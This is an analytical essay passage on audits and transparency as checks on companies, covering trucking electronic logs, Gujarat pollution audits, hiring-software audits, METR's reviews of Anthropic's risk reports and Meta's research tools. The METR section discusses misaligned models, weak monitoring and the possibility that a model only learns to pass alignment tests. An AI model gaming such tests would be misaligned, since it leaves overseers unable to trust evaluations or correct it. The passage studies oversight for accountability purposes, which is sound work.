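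It is unclear how common harassment is. Patton (2014) reports in *Survey* that an FMCSA survey found that few drivers felt harassed and that those with electronic logs experienced no more harassment than those with paper ones. But that was before the mandate, when most trucks with the devices belonged to carriers that had chosen to use them. In a later industry survey cited by Levy, 78% of drivers said that since the mandate they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, though Levy notes that the sample was not representative.

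Congress lets enforcement officials use data from the devices only to check compliance with the hours rules, which addresses drivers' worry that the police would search the logs for speeding or illegal parking. This limit does not apply to carriers, whose managers are the people most likely to punish a trucker for taking the wrong route. In FMCSA's words, a carrier is "free to use such data" unless it harasses the driver or breaks another safety rule.

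### Hours, speeding and crashes

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested whether the mandate worked in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, which the University of Arkansas has summarised. They used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed devices long before the deadline, so the mandate changed little for them. They compared how smaller carriers' records changed after December 2017 with how the control group's did.

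Single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. The researchers attribute the increase in unsafe driving to drivers trying to cover the same miles in less time under strict hours limits. Because the device monitors hours and not driving safety, some drivers replaced hours violations with unsafe driving, which research links to fatal truck crashes much more strongly than it does fatigue.

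The obvious weakness of the comparison is that a giant fleet is not much like a person with one truck. If freight was plentiful in 2018, for example, independent truckers might have hurried more than salaried fleet managers would allow, with or without a device. But that would not easily explain why hours violations fell so much at the same time.

The finding counts against the mandate as a safety measure, but it is not evidence of capture. The owner of a single-truck carrier is usually also its driver, so there is usually no separate employer reading the data and demanding more speed. Strict time limits and the need to earn a living are enough to produce the result.

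Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the speeding results but not the crash results. Comparing the eight months before and after 1 April 2018, when full enforcement began, he told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically.

Bryan's figures have no control group, and his "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force. They also cover the whole industry, so speeding could have fallen at big fleets while it rose among truckers working alone. Bryan's explanation is consistent with this. He credits the fleet systems that carriers often buy along with the log, because drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. If he is right, the bundling Levy describes improves safety through the employer surveillance she criticises.

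### Devices that erase the hours

In 2025 and 2026 the more urgent problem for FMCSA was that some electronic logs were false. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the agency removes those it finds faulty from its register. It revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). On 12 November 2026, a record 133 devices came off the register at once, including 12 that their providers withdrew voluntarily.

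FMCSA alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was still on the road. It said others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections, or made driving time look shorter by producing logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 mph (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). In sworn statements, drivers at one 200-truck fleet described an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours (CCJ, 2026, *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*). Two devices that FMCSA revoked in May had the same owner and address as the device in that case.

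These allegations, if true, are a clearer case of capture than anything in fleet-management software, because the carrier controls what the log contains while the public and any driver who would rather rest bear the risk. They closely fit Tirole's model of the bought supervisor. The device provider is the supervisor, and the carrier doesn't need a discreet way to reward it because the carrier is already its paying customer. Some drivers may welcome the extra hours and pay, so the carrier and the driver can both want a false record.

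FMCSA tightened its vetting of new devices in late 2025 but left self-certification in place. In November 2026 ATA proposed independent certification, which Canada already has. Lockridge notes that ATA's report cites an analysis in which fleets with tampering violations had a 56% higher crash rate. Carriers that tamper with logs probably cut other corners as well, so tampering may not explain the whole difference. *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that both groups supported the November device removals. Honest carriers have a good reason to want enforcement, since they compete with carriers that falsify logs to drive during required rest hours.

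FMCSA is also preparing two trials for 2027 that would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock or split their sleep differently, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). A driver held at a warehouse for three hours would then have less reason to falsify a log or to speed afterwards. But neither the trials nor the crackdown on false logs restricts how carriers may use accurate logs.

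### Separating the log from the management system

Levy suggests requiring vendors to separate the legally required log from the carrier's other monitoring. She draws on legal scholars Paul Ohm and Brett Frischmann's idea of a "governance seam," a deliberate break in a technology that restricts how data can be collected or used. In a truck, this could be a sealed recorder that keeps the full log for the driver and inspectors and sends the carrier only what it needs to comply with the law. A carrier that wanted speed, fuel and route data would have to buy a separate system. Levy notes that regulators discussed such a limit without success.

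Separation would do little about the most direct form of pressure. Carriers have a legal duty to check their drivers' hours, so they would still need to know how many hours each driver has left, and a dispatcher can use that number to see that someone has parked early. Separation also would not stop large fleets from installing whatever cameras they liked, as they did before the mandate. It would mainly help drivers at smaller carriers, whose employers would have to decide whether live tracking was worth paying for on its own.

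A clumsy separation might even hurt drivers. FMCSA argues that a bundled system can protect them by recording messages between drivers and dispatchers, and carriers must keep these messages among their supporting documents. A driver who says a dispatcher ordered her to keep going will want that message as evidence, but the rule's right of access covers only her own log.

A more promising approach would be to separate the legal log from the system that collects commercial data, and also limit how carriers use the log. They could use it to enforce the hours rules, but not to rank drivers or punish them for an unscheduled stop. This limit alone would be hard to enforce while one device collects both kinds of data, because a manager could always claim that a decision was based on the commercial data. With separate systems, an investigator could check which one the information came from.

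FMCSA has regulated fleet software before, in a small way. After many drivers complained that dispatchers woke them, it required any system that includes a log and can make noise to have a mute function for the sleeper berth. A limit on how employers use the data would go much further. When commenters in the 2015 rulemaking asked for stronger protection of device data than the law provided, FMCSA replied that this was beyond its authority and that it would not commit to asking Congress for more.

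## Audits paid for by the audited company

The device providers that allegedly erased truckers' driving hours sold to the carriers whose logs they kept. Auditors are usually in a similar position, because the company under audit chooses them, pays their fee and decides whether to hire them again the next year. A field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence of how this affects audits, and of what happens when someone else hires the auditor.

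### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat concluded that government inspections were not controlling industrial pollution and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board. Ordinarily, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

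The court added safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams need scientific qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. A firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

The audits were not credible. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while proper sampling at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The pollution board thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits because the board never followed them up, but lost.

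Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

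In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-check readings to put all pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 95 units, the re-check found 140 and the standard deviation was 60, the score would be (95 − 140)/60, or −0.75. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

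The researchers also arranged re-checks at some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than a spotless result. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common, a drop of 23 percentage points.

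Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their client. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting better firms. Higher fees alone don't explain it either, because the average payment rose by 21,000 rupees, while taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them.

The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the pollution board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations.

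The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the effect, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that each part needs the others. Without re-checks, a plant could still pay the auditor on the side. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and without an adequate fee, an auditor could not afford to take samples. In Tirole's terms, paying for accuracy raises the reward for honesty, while random assignment makes favours harder to deliver.

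Under the new system, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its filters were running that day. About 30% of plants under either system filed no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

Gujarat's auditors were external, qualified and certified by the state, yet more than a quarter of their readings were falsely reassuring. These results are a warning about the common distinction between internal and external audits in writing on AI. Verma and colleagues, for example, say that external audits avoid the subjectivity of developers checking their own systems and produce objective reports.

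### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a private labour standard that covers health and safety as well as wages and child labour. A local subcontractor had carried out the inspection. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows.

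In 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi found that the fire was arson, connected to an attempt to extort money from the owners, and sentenced two men to death. Many people had first assumed that the fire was an accident. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths.

The arson finding establishes who started the fire, but it does not excuse the blocked exits. Safety inspectors check exits because nobody can predict how a fire will start, and people need to get out just as quickly in an arson. The arsonists would probably have killed far fewer people if the doors had been open and the windows passable.

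It is less clear whether the owners had captured the certification. They benefited from it because Western retailers like to see a certificate, and the workers would suffer for any mistake. As in Gujarat, the certifier also had a commercial reason to be lenient. But a hurried inspector could have missed the problem, or managers could have locked the doors after the inspector left. A European clothing buyer could not have told from the certificate whether it followed a bribe, a careless visit or a staged one.

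### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was early to require AI audits by law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or screen candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

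The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the auditor divides the women's rate by the men's to get an impact ratio of 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though doing so might break others. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it does not measure how well the software finds people who can do the job.

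Employers have even more control over whether an audit happens. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, so a company worried about its ratios can avoid an audit by concluding that its recruiters always make the final decision.

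In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other websites. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may not use automated hiring software or may have decided that its software falls outside the rules. Neither researchers nor job applicants can therefore tell from the websites alone which employers broke the law, or how many did.

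The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department had received just two complaints in two years. It had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, where the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because few rejected applicants know that software turned them down.

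Kun argues that accountability requires a sanction, and New York barely had one. This is mostly a failure of enforcement. It is also capture if many employers avoided audits because they expected bad results, but nobody outside those companies knows how many did.

### HireVue's press release

HireVue sells software for video interviews and job assessments. Critics had attacked it for scoring applicants partly on their facial expressions. In January 2021 the company announced that it had stopped analysing faces, and it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In the announcement, HireVue quoted the audit as finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

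Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disagreed with the impression HireVue had given of it. In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (Fast Company, 2021), he wrote that the audit had examined only one narrow use, assessments for people early in their careers, and not the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that had drawn the criticism. HireVue let members of the public download the report only if they first accepted restrictions on sharing it.

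HireVue's announcement was a case of shielding, because it used a limited finding to answer a much broader complaint. Still, the company had commissioned an audit and let people read it, which was more than most of its competitors had done, and it would be a pity if other companies learned from its example to publish nothing. The shielding did not require a corrupt auditor, so the reforms that worked in Gujarat would not have stopped it. Requiring the auditor to write the public summary and state the audit's scope at the top might have prevented it.

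### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to the most detailed outside reviews of an AI developer. No city or court ordered them. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, conducted the reviews.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there is a low risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's previous report rated this risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August report argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm undetected, that they are probably not severely misaligned, and that if they were, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

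In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, the part of training meant to give a model the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Models become more capable every few months, so a conclusion that rests on their current limits will eventually stop holding.

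METR had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, but the omissions had the same effect as selective release, giving people who read only the public report too favourable a view. The public learned of this only because an outsider had seen both versions and was able to say so.

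Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and according to Jurkovic and colleagues its comments changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes a series of published reviews hard to judge, because any vetoed review would be missing from it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own account, so they could find flaws in the argument but could not check for themselves whether the monitoring worked as described.

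METR has objected to Anthropic's reports on other occasions, which suggests that it does not only want to please the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report had not adequately supported its claim about the risk of AI automating AI research. It published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

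### Access in place of a fee

For a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR got far more access. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate.

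An auditor that takes no fee has no income to lose by being strict, but it can still lose access, and it may not be able to publish what it has seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from accelerating other AI developers.

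METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on the New York police's edited video of the Miguel Richards shooting, but other researchers cannot check a description of missing evidence.

British members of parliament could not get the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

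Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is stronger. Slowing down rival developers is a respectable aim, and may even be good for safety, but it only justifies restricting who reads the report, not letting the company under review choose every reader. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks from a parliamentary committee, but it could then offer supervised reading at its offices, as it presumably did for METR.

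*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a promise that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September. Amodei promised evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority there that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors.

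METR's published criticism is good evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, though social ties could still soften a judgement that nobody else can check. The point about authority is stronger, because an AI company can decline its next review, while a bank can't turn away its supervisor. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

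The terms also vary from one review to the next. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none had the right to approve the text. But Anthropic had a full veto over the review METR published in October, because the reviewers had started under an older agreement. Readers have to check the terms of each review before deciding how much to trust it.

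### What would an AI auditor measure?

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second laboratory could sample the same pipe and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no comparable check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. She argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and that a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. METR's experience supports her, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

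This makes it difficult to copy the pay-for-accuracy part of the Gujarat system, because nobody can reward an auditor for getting close to the true level of risk if that level is unknown. Paying for agreement with a second auditor would be worse, since both might repeat the conventional view to be safe.

Testing the auditor is a partial way around the problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who commissions a report secretly changes something and then checks whether the report mentions it. A regulator could give an AI auditor a model with a planted fault, or records containing a known incident, and see whether the auditor finds it. Repeated failure would be a good reason to hire someone else, though passing would not prove that the auditor can find faults nobody has thought of.

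Another approach is to audit something easier to judge than the risk itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for AI researchers. An auditor would pick an experiment or a change to the training process and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, the work and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. A pattern of failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release models.

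An auditor can grade such an examination with more confidence than a claim that a model is safe, and a failing grade has consequences. But the examination would only complement a review of risk, because staff can thoroughly understand a system that is dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to adopt it themselves, with independent auditors working inside them. A company that could cancel the scheme after a bad month would have the same power over these auditors that Anthropic has over METR.

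### Audits that governments want

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist.

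If the companies hire the auditors, they will choose them and normally pay them. Because the accord is voluntary, the auditors' access will also depend on the companies' continued cooperation. Unless the new standards or the contracts require publication, a company could withhold a critical report and announce only that it had been audited. The arrangement would then match the ordinary Gujarat system, but without the requirement to send the report to the state.

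Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer covered by the law can't call off the audit when it expects bad news. But compulsion didn't make Gujarat's audits reliable, and a requirement of independence doesn't always bar the audited company from paying the auditor. Under New York's hiring law, an auditor can count as independent while taking its fee from the employer or the software vendor, provided it had no part in making or using the tool and has no other financial interest in the result.

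Bodkin and colleagues survey several proposals for making AI audits stricter, including a voluntary standard for evaluators' independence and access, and a scale of assurance levels whose upper levels require months of work inside the company and interviews with staff. Gillian Hadfield, one of Bodkin's co-authors, has separately proposed with Jack Clark that governments license private firms to check whether developers comply with the rules. Licensing would help keep out incompetent auditors, but it would do little about lenient ones if developers could still choose among the licensed firms. In Gujarat, the state certified auditors, and plants hired the accommodating ones.

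The more useful part of the Gujarat experiment for Illinois is probably that it separated the auditor's income from the client's approval. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors at random. This would be awkward at first, because few organisations can examine an advanced AI model and some will have ties to a developer. Developers would also object to an auditor who had spent the previous year with a rival. These problems are reasons for strict confidentiality and slow rotation. Even with only four or five qualified firms, a strict auditor would no longer have to worry about losing its next contract because of its report.

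Central payment would not settle the argument between Anthropic and Byrne's committee, since METR received no fee. To settle it, the law would have to specify who receives the full report. In Gujarat, the auditor sends it to the plant and the pollution board. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could receive an unredacted copy in confidence, and the auditor could publish its own conclusions and a description of anything the developer had removed.

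## Meta's transparency reports and research tools

Outsiders can also learn about a company's conduct without an auditor, either from reports the company writes about itself or from data it lets them analyse. In a report, the company chooses the question, the measure and the publication date, as AI companies do in their incident disclosures. When outsiders analyse the data, they choose the questions and do the counting, but the company still controls which data they see.

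Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, has offered both transparency reports and research tools. People who want to know what circulates on Facebook or Instagram depend heavily on one or the other, because users all see different feeds and only Meta can see all of them.

### CrowdTangle and the top ten lists

Facebook bought the start-up CrowdTangle in 2016. Its software let journalists and researchers search public posts and see how many interactions (reactions, comments and shares) each one received. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, began using it to post a daily list of the top ten link posts by American Facebook pages, ranked by interactions. Right-wing authors and news outlets almost always dominated the lists, according to *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* (Axios, 2021). In a typical example from July 2021, reproduced by Nieman Lab, the conservative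 commentator Ben Shapiro took four of the ten places.

Facebook executives complained that Roose was misrepresenting their site. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) described a year-long dispute among executives over how much the company should reveal. In April 2021, the dispute led Facebook to break up the CrowdTangle team, which had run almost independently until then. Facebook moved the tool under the staff who fight misinformation and hate speech, and CrowdTangle's co-founder, Brandon Silverman, stopped managing the team day to day.

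That could have been a sensible place for a research tool. But *Facebook grants transparency only to help its own image* (Gogarty and Webb, 2021), written for the liberal advocacy group Media Matters, quotes a former Facebook executive as saying that people had been enthusiastic about CrowdTangle's transparency "until it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like".

### Interactions and viewers

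Facebook had a good objection to the lists. It said that the posts with the most interactions are not the ones most people see, and that reach, the number of people who see a post, matters more.

Suppose a political post and a recipe appear on the same day:

| Post | Viewers | Share who react | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political post | 2 million | 8% | 160,000 |
| Recipe | 10 million | 0.5% | 50,000 |

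The political post ranks first by reactions, with more than three times as many as the recipe, but the recipe ranks first by viewers, with five times as many as the political post. Both rankings are correct. Reactions are a reasonable guide to which posts stir people up, but viewers are a better guide to what an ordinary user sees, so a reader who took Roose's list as a picture of the average feed would have been wrong.

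A list of the most-viewed posts can mislead too. Suppose that 40 political posts reach 2 million people each and five recipes reach 10 million each. The recipes fill the top five places, and the list looks harmless, but the political posts total 80 million views and the recipes only 50 million. Measuring how much of the feed is political requires knowing what share of all views went to each kind of post, and only Facebook had the data to calculate that.

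Other people drew up their own rankings. Dewey Square Group's *Who is Winning the Facebook Top Ten Battle* (2024) compares four competing top ten lists. It says that CrowdTangle's data, despite significant blind spots, is probably the best source for such a list.

### The report Facebook held back

On 18 August 2021 Facebook published the first *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which covered April to June. It ranked the 20 public posts, pages, links and web domains that the most American users had seen in their feeds. *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It's Rife With Disinformation* (Bond, 2021) reports that this was the first time the company had made such information public. The posts with the greatest reach tended to be innocuous, such as recipes and cute animals.

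Two days later, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and withheld it. Executives feared it would make the company look bad, according to internal emails described in Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*. The most-viewed link of that quarter was a news article suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a doctor in Florida. It had nearly 54 million views, Gizmodo reported.

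Facebook released the report the day after the Times story. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had held it back because "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make" (WHYY's *Facebook's most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*). He added that Facebook was guilty of "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company" and that the criticism was "not unfair", according to Verdict. He also argued that the episode showed how hard it is to define misinformation. He had a point, because the link led to a news story that its publisher later updated.

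But the difficulty of defining misinformation didn't justify hiding a list of popular links. If the figures needed fixing, Facebook could have published them with a warning, or at least mentioned the earlier report. It had reports for two quarters and published only the more flattering one until someone leaked the other. The episode also weakens the company's complaint about Roose, because Facebook's preferred measure had also produced an embarrassing result.

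Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. It did so "despite pleas from researchers, journalists", according to an Associated Press headline cited in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025). Researchers could apply to use a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, under tighter conditions.

### The dataset that left out half of American users

Academics had also tried a more formal arrangement through Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018 that gave researchers a Facebook dataset about web links. The dataset held more than 10 trillion numbers summarising 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Researchers could see how often users in different groups had viewed, clicked and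 shared each link.

On 10 September 2021 Facebook told roughly three dozen of these researchers that the American data had a serious flaw. The data left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of the company's US users. The company apologised, and a spokesperson blamed a technical error. Data from other countries was unaffected, but the flaw had distorted the findings of an unknown number of papers, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

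Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, three researchers at the University of Washington, had to add a note to their published paper on misinformation. They warned that their results described only the half of users who had engaged with political pages, and that this might have affected the findings.

The effect on another study was smaller and in an unexpected direction. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis with the corrected figures and found that fake news accounted for 7% of clicks, down from 10% in the original dataset. The missing users clicked on less fake news than the others, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

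Even the corrected figure was far too high for Facebook as a whole. In a representative sample of internet users from the market research firm Nielsen, only 2.5% of the clicks from Facebook went to fake news. Allen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the rule that a link needed at least 100 public shares to enter the dataset. Fake news gets more public shares per viewer than other links, so more of it passes the threshold. This rule, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, distorted the result more than the hidden error did.

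There is no good reason to treat the error as capture. Facebook gained nothing obvious from it, and its staff invited Allen's team to recheck their work and gave them early access to the corrected data. But the case shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. Researchers had used the data for two years without knowing that half the country was missing, and they would have had just as much trouble noticing an omission that made Facebook look better. Allen's team could judge the damage partly because they had a second source from outside Facebook.

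### Searching for scams as a regulator would

In 2018 Facebook introduced the Ad Library, a searchable public database of the advertisements running on its platforms. Unlike CrowdTangle, it is still available. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), used internal documents to describe what Meta did when regulators began relying on the library.

In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about a flood of scam ads, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could eventually cost up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been nearly $8 billion that year. They also realised that Japanese regulators were using Ad Library searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling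 scams.

Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to look for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, the searches had turned up nothing for four days in a row. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement.

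Meta then used the method elsewhere. It compiled a list of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for" and added the method to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Managers also proposed removing keyword search from the library, but dropped the idea because they expected regulators to object.

Stone replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads. He said staff check the Ad Library because "when fewer scam ads show up there", fewer exist on the platform. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said user reports of scams had halved in a year.

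The first part of this reply is true, since Meta did delete the ads and some people in Japan presumably kept their savings as a result. But suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches would find 400 of them. If Meta deletes those 400, the searches will find nothing while 96% of the scams are still running. A drop in search results would have been fair evidence of a drop in scams before the clean-up, but it was very weak evidence once staff were targeting the same searches.

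The fall in user reports is better evidence, because ordinary users don't search from a regulator's list. But the count is still Meta's own. In 2025 the European Commission also found that reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram could take 11 to 20 clicks. Needing that many clicks would keep reports low, but it would not explain a fall unless reporting had become harder.

This is the strongest case of capture in Meta's record. The company built the library as a transparency tool, then learned what people searched for in it and removed the scams they would find, leaving users exposed to the others. Reuters' documents do not establish that the cleaner results changed Japan's decision, and the responsible ministry declined to comment. But Meta's staff considered the tactic successful enough to repeat around the world.

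This was also a subtler form of control than withholding data. Meta kept the ad library open and let outsiders choose what to search for, but they had to search through Meta's own system, where the company could study their queries. A regulator could adapt Gujarat's random re-checks by drawing a random sample of all the ads users saw in a given week, so that Meta could not tell in advance which ones to clean up.

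### Researcher access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act replaced voluntary data access with a legal duty to provide it. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes two routes to the data.

On the first route, researchers ask the platform directly for data already public on its site, and the platform must provide it without undue delay, in real time if technically possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections. The requirement to be independent of commercial interests could well exclude a newspaper columnist like Roose.

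The second route, open since 29 October 2025, covers data that is not public. A researcher at a research institution applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. They may justify only stricter security, such as a closed system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. A third party can run that system, which would make it harder for the platform to watch what researchers look up.

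Under this second route, the platform does not decide who gets access, a safeguard CrowdTangle's users lacked. The route has been slow to start. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

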